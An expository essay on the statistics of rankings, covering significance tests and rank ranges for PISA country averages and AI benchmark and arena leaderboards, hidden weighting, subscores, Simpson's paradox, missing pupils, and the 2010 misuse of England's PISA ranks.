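### Testing the gap between two averages

Two countries with different averages may still be equally good, because each average comes from a sample. The standard check divides the gap by its own standard error. For averages m1 and m2 with standard errors SE1 and SE2,

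z = (m1 − m2) / √(SE1² + SE2²)

Each country draws its sample separately, so the two errors are independent, and the squares of independent errors add up. If the countries were truly equal, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about one time in 20. Statisticians call a gap beyond that range significant at the 95% level. (England's national report defines a significant finding as one with less than a 1 in 20 chance of being due to error. That is a common slip. The 1 in 20 is the chance that two equal countries would show such a gap, which is different from the chance that two countries showing it are equal.)

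For a change between cycles, the standard error also includes the square of the linking error under the root. Whether the change is significant depends too on how precisely each country's average is known, so changes of the same size can be significant for one country and not for another. In science, Uruguay's rise of 9 points since 2022 was significant, but Japan's fall of 9 points was not.

In the OECD's science table, the United Kingdom averaged 511, Finland 504 and the United States 502. The United Kingdom's 7-point lead over Finland is statistically significant, but its 9-point lead over the United States is not.

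The explanation is that the American average is less certain. The table omits the standard errors, but it is possible to work back to a rough value. The United States is statistically level with Belgium, 12 points below it, and not with Lithuania, 14 points below. If the other countries have standard errors of about 2.4 points, which is an assumption, the American one must be about 6. The United Kingdom's lead over Finland then gives

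z = 7 / √(2.4² + 2.4²) ≈ 2.1

and its lead over the United States gives

z = 9 / √(2.4² + 6²) ≈ 1.4

Other assumptions would change these numbers, but the table's results are possible only if the American standard error is larger than the Finnish one.

According to the OECD's note on the United States, 4,625 American pupils in 144 schools completed the test, compared with 5,619 in 183 schools in England. The United States also has one of the widest spreads of science scores in PISA. A small sample of schools and a wide spread of scores both increase the standard error. Low response rates in the American sample, and some non-response in England's, can also bias the results, but the standard error does not measure this bias.

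In reading, Australia's score of 491 is significantly lower than England's 497, but the United States' even lower score of 490 is not significantly different from England's.

A gap that is not statistically significant may still be real. With a z of 1.4 and no other evidence, the odds are roughly 11 to 1 that the United Kingdom's true average in science is higher than the United States'. "Not significantly different" means that the data leave the order in doubt. Newspapers that translate it as "equal" understate the evidence for a difference, while those that quote the rank overstate it.

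### Rank ranges

These ties do not sort countries into separate groups, so a line drawn under a "top group" will divide some countries whose scores are statistically tied. The United Kingdom is tied with the United States, and the United States is tied with Finland, but the United Kingdom is ahead of Finland. The United States is tied with 13 other systems, from the United Kingdom in eighth place to Belgium in 21st. The United Kingdom and Belgium are 21 points apart, or about a year of schooling by the OECD's rule of thumb.

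A rank range avoids the problem by giving each country a span of positions. The simplest way to calculate the range is to count the systems that scored significantly higher and those whose scores were not significantly different. In science, seven systems scored significantly higher than the United States and 13 did not differ significantly from it, so its range was 8th to 21st. K-12 Dive reported its rank as 13th.

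The same method gives England a range of 10th to 11th in mathematics, 8th to 10th in science and 4th to 11th in reading. Its one-place rise in mathematics is therefore no bigger than the uncertainty in its 2025 position. The reading range is wide because three countries scored significantly higher than England and seven were statistically level with it, so "joint ninth" is one of several positions consistent with the data.

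A more elaborate method is simulation. A computer draws a random score for every country from a bell curve centred on its average, with the standard error as its width, and ranks the results. It repeats this thousands of times, and a country's range is the span that contains, say, 95% of its ranks. This range is usually narrower than the one from counting, because a country reaches an extreme rank only when it changes places with several others in the same draw. To finish eighth, for example, the United States would have to overtake five countries at once.

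Cut-offs such as "top ten" are especially fragile. The OECD's own executive summary uses one, listing the United Kingdom among the systems in the top ten in all three subjects. In the list of averages from Singapore's Ministry of Education, the United Kingdom is tenth in both reading and mathematics. It leads Australia by 494 to 491 in reading and Canada by 488 to 485 in mathematics, and a gap of 3 points is almost certainly too small to be significant.

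### The same test for AI models

On a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, the standard error follows from the score. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), taking the questions as a sample of all those the benchmark's makers could have asked. Suppose that one model gets 90% of 500 questions right and another gets 88%. Their standard errors are 1.34 and 1.45 percentage points, and

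z = 2 / √(1.34² + 1.45²) ≈ 1.0

This is well short of 1.96. The gap would have to be nearly 4 points to be significant, so when several models on a leaderboard score between 88% and 90%, their order is largely due to luck.

That calculation treats the two sets of questions as separate samples, as PISA has to do with the pupils of two countries. But both models answered the same 500 questions, and a comparison that uses this fact is sharper. A question that both models get right, or both get wrong, does nothing to separate them, however hard it is. Only the questions on which they differ matter. If the first model alone is right on b questions and the second alone on c, the test becomes

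z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b − c must be 10, the difference between 450 and 440 right answers. If the models differ on 20 questions and the first is right on 15 of them, z is 10/√20, or about 2.2, and the lead is significant. If they differ on 98, as expected if their successes were unrelated, z is 1.0 again. Published scores can therefore be too coarse to establish a real difference between two models. Checking for one requires each model's result on every question, which a table of percentages does not give.

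Arenas need a different calculation. Their scores put the Bradley–Terry strengths on the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, where a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points. For a gap of d points, the chance that the higher-rated model wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d = 10, this comes to 51.4%. A user who tried both models on 100 requests would, on average, prefer the higher-rated one about 51 times and the other about 49 times. With d = 100, it comes to 64%.

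It takes about 4,600 direct votes to distinguish a 51.4% chance of winning from an even one. Arena's published margins are similar, at about 10 points either way for the model with 4,273 votes.

Two scores can differ significantly even when their margins of error overlap, though readers often take overlap as proof of a tie. If two models each have a margin of 10 points and the errors are independent, the margin on the difference in their scores is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. A gap of 16 points is therefore significant, even though the two intervals overlap.

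More votes shrink the margin of error but don't make the gap more important. With about 50,000 direct votes between two models, a gap of 3 points would be statistically significant, yet the better model would still win only 50.4% of the time. PISA readers can at least judge the size of a gap using the rule of thumb about years of schooling. The nearest equivalent on an arena is the chance of winning, which readers have to work out from the scores.

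### A few votes, a different prompt

The margins of error on an arena assume that the votes are roughly a random draw. Several groups of researchers have studied what happens when they are not. Sadeghi and colleagues cite a study in which Huang and colleagues changed the top-ranked model by dropping a tiny fraction of the votes. They also cite a study by Min and colleagues, which showed that people could manipulate an arena's ranking by rigging votes.

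A lead can be statistically significant and still depend on fewer than one vote in a hundred. If two models meet 100,000 times with no ties, the lead is significant once one of them has about 620 more wins than the other (1.96 × √100,000). Removing 621 of the leader's wins, or 0.6% of all the votes, would then reverse the order.

Chance would hardly ever remove 621 wins from the same side, so the difference passes the test. But a company might produce the same effect by adding votes for its own model, and so might an influx of users with unusual tastes. The finding therefore adds little to the published margin if the reader trusts the voters. Otherwise, the margin is too small, and no formula based on random sampling can show by how much.

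The choice of formula can also affect rank. Sadeghi and colleagues cite comparisons in which different scoring systems, such as Elo and its relative Glicko, put the same models in different orders. Rankings can be unstable partly because classic Elo updates the scores after every contest, so the final scores depend in part on the order of the votes. The Bradley–Terry method fits all the votes at once, so their order doesn't affect the scores, and the criticism applies less to an arena that uses it.

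On fixed benchmarks, the equivalent of dropping a vote is making a trivial change to a question. In a 2024 study, Alzahrani and colleagues made small changes to a benchmark, such as reordering the answer options, and the rankings shifted substantially. A pupil who knows the capital of Peru will pick it whether it is option A or option D. If a model's answer depends on the letter, it reflects something other than knowledge, so a ranking based on one order of the options partly measures how well that order happened to suit each model.

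That study's results for particular models are now out of date, and some current tests use a different format. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has no lettered options to shuffle, but its instructions could still be worded differently. A tester can run several versions to see whether the wording matters and add the variation between them to the standard error, much as the OECD does with the linking error.

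### Large gaps

Defenders of rankings can reply that these objections apply only to close calls, and many differences are larger. In science the Chinese jurisdictions scored 597 and Singapore 560. For that 37-point gap not to be significant, its standard error would have to be about 19, roughly three times the rough figure for the United Kingdom and the United States. Singapore's 19-point lead over Macao is also significant. Neither the Chinese jurisdictions nor Singapore are statistically level with any other system, so their first and second places reflect real differences in performance, at least among the pupils who were eligible for the test.

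Sampling error is equally unlikely to explain large gaps between AI models. On 500 questions, 90% against 70% gives a z of about 8 even without pairing, and changing a few questions would not plausibly reverse the order. The differences at the top of the recent Arena snapshot were much smaller, but the fourth-placed model's rank spread of 3 to 10 still ruled out first and second place.

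## What an average hides: subscores and subgroups

Even a lead too large to be luck can depend on how much someone decides each part of the total should count. Suppose model A scores 95 in mathematics, 90 in coding and 60 in factual reliability, while model B scores 82, 82 and 80. With equal weights, A averages 81.7 and B 81.3, so A leads by a third of a point. If factual reliability counts twice, A averages 76.25 and B 81, so B leads by 4.75 points.

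### How weights pick a winner

A little algebra covers every possible weight. If reliability makes up a share w of the total and the other two tests split the rest equally, A's lead is

10.5(1 − w) − 20w = 10.5 − 30.5w

This reaches zero when w is about 0.344. With equal weights, w is 0.333, so A would lose its lead if reliability's share of the total rose by just over one percentage point.

Even with equal weights, a model's average depends on how the publisher divides up the tests. Suppose the publisher splits mathematics into algebra and geometry, and each model scores the same on both halves as it did on the whole. Mathematics then makes up half of the total, and A's lead grows to 3.5 points.

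A test's influence on the ranking also depends on how much its scores vary, so a test that nearly every model has solved hardly affects the order, whatever its official weight. In an index of three equally weighted tests, a test on which every model scores between 96 and 98 can add at most two thirds of a point to the gap between two models' overall scores. A test with scores from 40 to 80 can add more than 13 points.

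Mistral Large 4 scores about 26 on the Intelligence Index, which weights its categories equally. Its score would rise to 29.0 if knowledge work, its best category, counted twice, and would fall to 23.4 if science counted twice instead. Other models' scores would change too, so a buyer who cares mostly about science can't tell from the published score where Mistral's model would rank. This is one reason to let users set the weights.

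PISA ranks education systems in one subject at a time, so people who quote it decide how to weight the subjects when they choose which ranking to quote. In 2025 there was a fourth ranking, for computational problem solving. The United Kingdom was in the top ten in science, reading and mathematics, but the OECD's table for problem solving puts it 12th, with a rank range of 11th to 14th by the counting method. Hong Kong was 17th in science and sixth in problem solving, while Türkiye was 19th in science and 42nd in problem solving.

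### Scoring rules with hidden weights

A scoring rule can give some tasks far more weight than others without listing any weights. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks that ask AI coding agents to make existing software run faster. Two of these, GSO and SWE-fficiency, have public leaderboards with eight entries in common. In the spring of 2026, the two leaderboards ranked 9 of the 28 possible pairs in opposite order. Two unrelated rankings would do so for about 14 pairs, so the agreement was better than chance but loose enough for a developer to quote whichever position was more flattering.

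The two benchmarks disagree partly because they have different tasks and partly because of the scoring rule. SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks, but its rule penalizes small speed-ups so heavily that an entry's ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score. When Chen and colleagues capped the penalty, six of the eight entries changed rank.

A few very low scores can dominate a harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of one over each score. An agent that scores 1 on 98 tasks and 0.01 on the other two has an ordinary average of 0.98, but its harmonic mean is 100/(98 + 200), or 0.34, because the two low scores supply two thirds of the sum. The harmonic mean suits a company that can't tolerate a single badly slowed program, but it misleads anyone who takes the score to describe typical performance over hundreds of tasks.

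Averages of ranks favour models that are never bad. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, studied TabArena, a leaderboard that compares 27 models for making predictions from tables of data on 51 datasets. They added an imaginary model that came sixth on every dataset, and it ranked first overall on two of the leaderboard's five measures, average rank and Elo. A second imaginary model, which came first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest, missed the top ten on four of the five measures. For example, a model that comes first among 28 on 60% of datasets and last on the other 40% has an average rank of 11.8.

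The same thing happened with a real model, RealMLP. It led TabArena's first published leaderboard, but in the later analysis it matched the best model on only two of the 51 datasets. It ranked well mainly because it seldom did badly. Tschalzev and colleagues accept that this suits someone who needs one model for data of an unknown kind. Someone who already knows the data would do better to look up the results for similar datasets.

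### Equal totals, different abilities

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Cartography* that two models can have the same total score but different abilities. On a benchmark whose questions draw on two abilities, such as arithmetic and reading, one model could be strong in arithmetic and weak in reading, and the other the reverse. Their strengths can be set so that both have the same expected number of right answers. With 50 questions of each kind, one might get 45 arithmetic and 25 reading questions right and the other 25 and 45, for a total of 70 each.

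They also state a less obvious result, that two models can match on every benchmark in a collection and still differ in general ability. In their statistical model, the chance of a right answer depends on a general ability, which helps on all the benchmarks, and an ability specific to each benchmark. If the two kinds count equally, a model with a general ability of 2 and specific abilities of 0 has the same chance on every question as a model with a general ability of 1 and specific abilities of 1. The first model would probably do better on a new benchmark, where the second model's specific abilities might be of no use.

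The proof shows that such pairs can exist, but not how common they are. Hardy and colleagues' data give some idea of how much the total can mislead. They analysed 4,287 models submitted to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard by March 2025. When they re-ranked the models by estimated general ability, correcting for several kinds of noise, about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The total separated strong models from weak ones fairly well but was a poor guide to which was strongest. Many of the entries were variants of the same few models, and all of them are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current leaderboards.

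### Leads that reverse on some systems

A buyer usually wants a tool for one purpose, but a leaderboard pools results for several. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, ran 16 methods that trace faults in large online services to their source. These methods are not language models, but their leaderboards also pool results from several systems into one score. For each pair of methods, Hu and colleagues calculated one method's lead over the other on every system, then the average of those leads (the margin) and their standard deviation (the spread). Among published methods, 14 of the 15 leads with a margin above the spread held on every system in the benchmark. Of the eight with a margin below the spread, six reversed on at least one system.

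This result is partly arithmetic. In a set of three numbers, none can be more than about 1.15 standard deviations below the average, and in a set of four the limit is 1.5. Each of these benchmarks covers three or four systems, so a lead more than 1.5 times its spread cannot reverse on any system. Only two of the six reversals were statistically significant on the system where they occurred, so some of the others may be noise. The finding is still useful because the leaderboards publish the margin but not the spread, and a reader needs both to judge whether a lead is likely to hold on a particular system.

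Hu and colleagues also simulated a buyer's choice by ranking the methods on all but one of the systems and then checking the order on the one left out. In eight of 36 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking, the higher-ranked method was less accurate on the left-out system. In all eight cases the margin was smaller than the spread.

Hu and colleagues examined 23 research papers on fault tracing. All the researchers who had tested more than one system published results for each, but papers typically claim superiority across the benchmark as a whole. A vendor who quoted such a claim to a customer, but left out published results that reversed the ranking on the customer's own kind of system, would be using the result selectively.

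An overall score can also hide what a change to a single model achieves. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that planned industrial maintenance in 40 scenarios, with and without extended reasoning. The overall scores were similar, but with reasoning the clarity score rose from 61% to 92%, while the scores for retrieving data and ordering steps correctly did not change. The agent also took 21.5% longer, which is worthwhile for someone who has to read the plans but not for someone who only needs the right data.

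### When a subscore adds only noise

Subscores can be much less precise than the total because they rest on fewer questions. For a model that gets 90% right, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points on 500 questions but 4.2 on a category of 50. If the models or pupils who do well on one part nearly always do well on the others, the total may be a better guide to ability on a part than that part's own score.

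In PISA, pupils who do well in one subject nearly always do well in the others. The OECD reports an average correlation within countries of 0.88 between pupils' results in science and mathematics, 0.87 between science and reading, and 0.80 between mathematics and reading, where 1 would be a perfect match. At these values, an exact average of the three subjects would account for about 88% of the variation in pupils' reading ability. A separate reading score can add only the remaining 12%, and it has its own measurement error.

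In 2008, the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a criterion for deciding whether a subscore is worth reporting. A pupil's true subscore is the average result they would get if they could sit endless equivalent versions of one part of an exam. The subscore from a single sitting meets the criterion only if it predicts the true subscore better than the total score from that sitting does.

Each prediction accounts for some share of the variation in the true subscores. For the observed subscore, the share equals its reliability, Rs, which is the fraction of the variation in observed scores that comes from real differences instead of noise. For the observed total, the share is r²Rt, where Rt is the reliability of the total and r is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total. A publisher should therefore report the subscore if

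Rs > r²Rt

Suppose the total has a reliability of 0.92 and the subscore 0.75. If r is 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.83, so the total is the better predictor. If r is 0.85, the right-hand side is 0.66, so the subscore is worth reporting. A subscore is worth reporting if its part of the test is long enough to measure well or different enough from the rest. A publisher can also combine the two predictors, which moves a noisy subscore partway towards the value predicted from the total.

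Hardy and colleagues' results on the Open LLM Leaderboard give the objection some support. Their measure of general ability had a reliability of 0.85. After they separated out general ability, the part specific to each benchmark had a reliability of 0.68 for following instructions and 0.62 for mathematics, but only 0.25 to 0.29 for the other four benchmarks. These figures come from small random samples of the questions, so the full benchmarks would be more reliable. They also come from models of every size, so differences in general ability outweigh everything else. Among a few leading models with similar general ability, the total is less informative, and the criterion favours subscores more often.

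For AI agents, results on different benchmarks seem to correlate less. Patel and colleagues cite an analysis by Bandel and colleagues of six agent benchmarks, where correlations between rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. At 0.32, knowing an agent's position on one benchmark barely helps predict its position on the other.

PISA's subscores also survive the objection better than the pupils' correlations suggest, because the OECD reports them for countries. Averaging over thousands of pupils removes most of the noise, and even a modest difference can then be real. Belgium and Czechia both scored 490 in science:

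| | Explaining phenomena | Evaluating designs | Evaluating information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 481 | 493 | 496 |
| Czechia | 490 | 492 | 484 |

Belgium and Czechia have the same total score of 490, but compared with other systems, evaluating information is Belgium's strongest skill and Czechia's weakest. A ministry trying to improve science teaching would start in a different place in each country. The OECD warns that such figures show a country's relative strengths and weaknesses and don't indicate large absolute gaps. That warning is fair for differences of 10 or 15 points.

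Subscores can also show how easily a rank can change. Macao came third in science overall but fifth in explaining phenomena, behind Chinese Taipei and Japan. The three systems' overall scores do not differ significantly, so their overall order means little.

### Simpson's paradox

Results for subgroups bring in a complication that subscores lack, since the groups may be larger in one country than in another. Take two imaginary countries:

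| | Advantaged pupils | Other pupils | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 520 (40% of pupils) | 440 (60%) | 472 |
| Country B | 510 (70% of pupils) | 430 (30%) | 486 |

Country A is 10 points ahead in both groups and 14 points behind overall. This is Simpson's paradox, which the statistician Edward Simpson described in 1951. It arises here because a larger share of B's pupils belong to the higher-scoring group. If each country's pupils were split equally between the two groups, A would lead by 480 to 470.

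An employer deciding where to recruit may reasonably care about B's average of 486, while a minister looking for schools to copy should pay more attention to the group results. Even the group results don't isolate the effect of schools, because advantaged families in A may be better off than advantaged families in B.

The OECD's own social categories cannot produce the paradox in quite this form. In each country, it counts the top quarter of pupils by family background as advantaged and the bottom quarter as disadvantaged, so the groups make up the same share everywhere. The share of immigrant pupils, however, varies a great deal between countries. Immigrant pupils also tend to be poorer. On average across 29 OECD countries, 41% of them were disadvantaged, against 21% of other pupils, and 71% of those born abroad mainly spoke another language at home. Once the OECD had allowed for family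 background and home language, immigrant pupils did better in science than other pupils in 13 systems, and there was no significant difference in another 10. Someone who compares only the two raw averages may blame immigrant pupils' schools for a difference that comes largely from income and language.

The paradox cannot arise between two models on a fixed benchmark, because every model gets the same tasks, but it can arise on an arena. The basic Bradley–Terry method adjusts for the strength of a model's opponents but not for the type of request. A model that happened to receive more of the requests it handles well would look better than it is, and could rank above a model that beats it on every type.

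### Gaps that narrow and widen at once

In PISA 2025, the gap in scores between advantaged and disadvantaged pupils was narrower than in 2022, on average across OECD countries. This looks better than it is, because the gap narrowed mainly because advantaged pupils' scores fell.

| Change in score, 2022 to 2025 | Science | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged pupils | −8 | −20 | −14 |
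| Disadvantaged pupils | no significant change | −4 | no significant change |
| All pupils | no significant change | −14 | −9 |

A minister could truthfully announce that the social gap had narrowed, but crediting a programme for poorer pupils would be selective, because the OECD published the explanation alongside the gap. On a more favourable reading, something may have protected disadvantaged pupils, who roughly held their level in two subjects while scores were falling, though the averages don't show what it was.

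The gap in science scores between the 10th and 90th percentiles has grown by about 3 points since 2022 and by more than 15 since 2018. It is now 259 points, the largest PISA has recorded. The lowest-scoring tenth of pupils had their worst average since the science series began in 2006, while the average for the highest-scoring tenth had changed little.

The social gap and the gap in achievement can move in opposite directions because most low scorers do not come from the poorest families. In science, 37% of disadvantaged pupils were below Level 2, the OECD's minimum standard, compared with 26% of all pupils. Disadvantaged pupils are a quarter of the total, so they make up just over a third of those below Level 2. A government and its opponents can therefore quote the same volume accurately to claim that inequality has fallen or risen.

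The gender gap in science averaged almost zero in 2025, and this too came from two differences that cancelled out. Girls scored 12 points higher than boys among the lowest-achieving pupils, while boys scored 10 points higher than girls among the highest-achieving. Boys' scores were more spread out, so there were more boys at both extremes. A ministry that saw only the average might conclude that the gap had closed and stop helping struggling boys and encouraging the most able girls. The averages do show a gap in the other subjects, with girls ahead by 30 points in reading and boys by 13 in mathematics.

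A stable national average can hide a widening spread of scores, much as Australia's average hid the differences between its states. Singapore's average science score hardly changed between 2022 and 2025, but its share of low performers rose by 2.1 percentage points and its share of top performers by 1.7. The spread of its scores widened in all three subjects.

### Languages, tasks and users

An AI model can also do better for some users than for others. Language could be one reason, because developers train their models on far more English than Persian. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) reports how four models from 2025 did on 433 questions, asked in both Persian and English, from Iran's doctoral entrance exams in electrical and computer engineering. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 79% to 80% right, and Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 71% to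 72%. For three of the four models, the difference between Persian and English was less than 5 percentage points. An English score was a reasonable guide to performance in Persian here, but that may not hold for other subjects or languages, because technical exams use a narrow vocabulary and Persian has far more written material than many languages.

The larger difference was between tasks, and it shows how a subscore can mislead. Some of the models scored low in electrical engineering because they were weak on questions that included a figure. A university that saw only the results by subject might have barred the models from electrical engineering, even though it could have used them for questions without figures. Much as in Simpson's paradox, the subjects looked different because they contained different mixtures of questions with and without figures.

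Neither these results nor Arena's categories divide users into groups, which would be the closest match to PISA's results by family background. For example, a category can show that a model does well on French requests, but not whether it serves a French pensioner as well as a French programmer.

Small categories have the same problem as short subtests, which is why the margin at the top of Arena's French ranking was so wide. With many categories, some will also produce an impressive result by luck. If two equally good models compete in 20 independent categories, the chance of at least one statistically significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A company whose model is seventh overall can usually find a category where it comes first, and quoting only that category is as selective as quoting only the total.

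### Right once or right every time

An ordinary score is also an average over attempts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one right answer per family was enough, all five scored 100%.

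Occasional errors would be expected to cause much of the drop. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each try, independently of the others, gets four in a row right about 89% of the time. The lower figure is still worth publishing because readers seldom do this calculation themselves. If a company has the same model process 100 documents, the chance of at least one mistake is about 95%. For some uses, what matters is whether the model makes even one mistake, as in safety tests that look for worst-case behaviour.

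Kelly and colleagues chose easy questions on which a failure would look absurd, and built each family from one that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Error rates on everyday requests of similar difficulty are therefore probably lower. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text. Someone who uses a model only for text can therefore disregard many of the failures, while someone who uses it to read charts should expect an error rate higher than the overall one.

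Ranking models by reliability can change their order. *SO-Arena* (2026) measures performance and reliability separately for 18 models, and the two most reliable ranked eighth and sixth in performance. One part of its reliability measure is whether a model keeps its answer when the options are reordered. Failures to do so disturbed benchmark rankings in 2024. Fourteen of the 18 models scored above 0.8 on this part. On another part, some models with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did better than some with 9 or 27 billion, so size alone did not determine reliability.

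## The conditions attached to a result

Even a reliable score holds only for the pupils or models that took the test and for the way the testers ran it. Most caveats concern who took the test, the conditions they took it under, whether the result is comparable with earlier ones, or what the test doesn't measure. Few would change any given conclusion. To identify those that would, a reader needs to know the likely direction of the error and how large it would have to be to reverse the conclusion.

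Nobody can correct a score for what the test leaves out. PISA has no music test, so no adjustment to Finland's results would show how well Finnish schools teach music. This omission matters only to people who use the ranking to judge schooling in general.

### Missing pupils

The OECD attached asterisks to six countries in PISA 2025 for missing at least one sampling standard: Albania, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the United States. Advisers on testing and sampling reviewed the data in February 2026, and the OECD's guide for readers allows for later adjustments if new evidence appears. Some samples without an asterisk are incomplete too. For example, the Kurdistan Region of Iraq's results cover only public schools, and Lebanon's leave out the two governorates most affected by conflict.

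An asterisk doesn't show the direction or size of any error. If a share q of pupils is missing, and they would have averaged d points less than the pupils who sat the test, the published average is too high by q × d. If a tenth of pupils are missing and the difference is 50 points, the average is 5 points too high. Absent pupils tend to be weaker, so their absence usually raises a country's published average.

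The asterisks on six other countries hardly affect England's rise in 2025, because none of the six ranked above England in science or reading. If their averages are too high, correcting them would not change England's rank, except that it would no longer share ninth place in reading with New Zealand.

England also had some non-response in 2025, although the OECD did not mark the United Kingdom's results with an asterisk as it had in 2022. England's sample averaged about 31 pupils per school instead of the intended 40, a shortfall of 23%. Small schools account for some of this, and weighting corrects for some of the rest. But even if the whole shortfall were uncorrected non-response and the 2022 sample were perfect, the missing pupils would have had to average about 57 points less than those tested to produce all of England's 13-point gain in science. If weaker pupils were also missing in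 2022, the two errors at least partly cancel, and if more of them were missing in 2022 than in 2025, the true gain was larger than 13 points.

Sometimes the public lacks the information to make such a judgement. In 2021 the education researcher John Jerrim complained to the UK's statistics regulator about "serious flaws" in the most recent PISA data. According to Tes, his analysis showed that low achievers were under-represented in the English and Welsh samples. Jerrim also pointed out that England had analysed the bias from non-response but had not published the analysis. Ed Humpherson, the regulator's director general, defended the OECD's technical standards in *Ed Humpherson response to Professor Jerrim* (2021). The regulator also wrote to the statisticians of the four UK nations about how they reported the data. Because the bias analysis was unpublished, a minister who quoted England's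 result without mentioning it was not using PISA selectively, and any fault lay with whoever had withheld it.

### Children outside the sample

PISA samples only 15-year-olds who are still at school, so a country where many weaker pupils drop out early can look better than one that keeps them. Boussim (2023), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias in PISA Rankings*, works out the best and worst cases for 77 countries in 2018. Let p be the share of a country's 15-year-olds that the sample covers, m the average of those who took the test, and L the lowest score anyone in that country got. In the best case, the missing children would have done as well as the others, and the true average is m. In the worst case, every one of them would have scored L. The true average therefore lies between

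(1 − p)L + pm and m

The range is wider where coverage is poorer. Boussim ranks all the countries by their upper limits, which gives the official order, and again by their lower limits. In the printed table, the lower-limit ranks don't match the limits beside them. For example, Boussim highlights Germany's rise from 20th to sixth in mathematics, but sorting by the lower limits puts Germany ninth. The last column below uses the ranks from sorting the lower limits.

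| Mathematics, 2018 | Coverage | Lower limit | Upper limit | Official rank | Rank by lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 95% | 551 | 567 | 2nd | 1st |
| Korea | 88% | 483 | 525 | 7th | 16th |
| United Kingdom | 85% | 444 | 502 | 19th | about 32nd |
| Germany | 99% | 499 | 500 | 20th | 9th |

These changes are big, but they assume that all of the missing 15% would have scored as low as the weakest pupil in the sample, which is very unlikely. British 15-year-olds have to be in school, so few of the missing pupils can have dropped out. Schools may have excused some from the test, and the population estimate may be slightly off.

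A better check is to ask how weak the missing children would have to be to reverse the order of two countries. Suppose that in both countries they would have averaged d points less than the children who took the test. If country A leads by g points, and shares qA and qB of the children are missing, the lead disappears when

d = g / (qA − qB)

Korea led Germany by 25 points, with 11.9% of its children missing against Germany's 0.7%. To erase that lead, the missing children in both countries would have to score about 225 points below the pupils tested. The missing Korean children would then average 300, below the 325 of the Dominican Republic, the lowest-scoring country in the table, so Korea's lead is safe. Mexico led Bosnia and Herzegovina by less than 2 points, with 34% of its children missing against 18%, so a gap of only 11 points would erase its lead. Mexico's dropouts would almost certainly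 have scored at least that far below the pupils who stayed on, so that order is probably wrong.

Boussim's table also mislabels the top scorer in mathematics as "China". The 2018 entry covered only four jurisdictions, which also took part in 2025 and have about 14% of the country's population. Their results were the best in the world and are often reported as China's, but PISA provides no evidence that the country as a whole did best. For China to beat Singapore's 560 points in science in 2025, the rest of the country would have to average about 554, more than third-placed Macao scored. If the rest matched the OECD average, China would score about 498 and rank behind the United Kingdom.

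### England's fall from 7th to 25th

In one clear case, ministers ignored a published caveat about the first PISA cycle. In the Department for Education's press release of 7 December 2010 on the 2009 results, *Major international study shows England’s 15-year-olds performing poorly*, Michael Gove, then the education secretary, said that in "just nine years" England had dropped from 7th to 25th in reading, from 8th to 27th in mathematics and from 4th to 16th in science. He said the results underlined "the urgent need to reform our school system".

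The OECD had warned against this comparison in its report on the United Kingdom. The British samples in 2000 and 2003 had missed the response-rate standards, so "no trend comparisons are possible for these years" (quoted in New Statesman, 2012). Only the 2006 and 2009 results were comparable. The department's table of England's ranks left out 2003 but kept 2000.

In September 2012 the chief inspector of schools, Michael Wilshaw, made the same comparison on the BBC. David Miliband, a Labour MP and former schools minister, complained to the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics. Its chair, Andrew Dilnot, criticised both Wilshaw and the department in an open letter to Miliband, *Programme for International Student Assessment statistics*. The press release had given ranks without advice on comparing them over time or any mention that more countries now took part. Dilnot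 wrote that such weaknesses were "not just a technical footnote" but part of the evidence. PISA was not an official statistic, so the authority had no formal power over it, but Dilnot thought the department should have tried to meet similar standards.

Full Fact's *Statistics watchdog 'concerned' by Department for Education claim* (2012) reports that when the fact-checking organisation objected to the comparison in 2010, officials defended it by pointing to research they had commissioned to deal with the faults in the early data. Other academics told Full Fact that the research did not fully solve the problem. The department was entitled to disagree with the OECD, but the press release did not tell readers about the disagreement.

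The notes to the release contain enough to show what remains of the claim without the year 2000.

| England | Rank in 2000 (of 32) | Rank in 2006 (of 57) | Rank in 2009 (of 65) | Pupils below Level 2 in 2006 | Pupils below Level 2 in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 7th | 17th | 25th | 18.9% | 18% |
| Mathematics | 8th | 25th | 27th | 19.9% | 20.2% |
| Science | 4th | 14th | 16th | 16.7% | 15% |

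Over the nine years, England lost 49 places across the three subjects, 37 of them before 2006, in the period that the OECD had ruled out for comparison. In the three comparable years, it lost eight places in reading and two in each of the other subjects. Eight more countries took part in 2009 than in 2006, and one newcomer, Shanghai, came top in all three subjects. Meanwhile, the shares of students who were very weak in reading and in science fell slightly. A minister could still have said that England had slipped in the rankings since 2006, especially in reading, but not that it had "plummeted", the word attributed to Gove in Tes' *Gove accused of building on shaky Pisa foundations* (2012).

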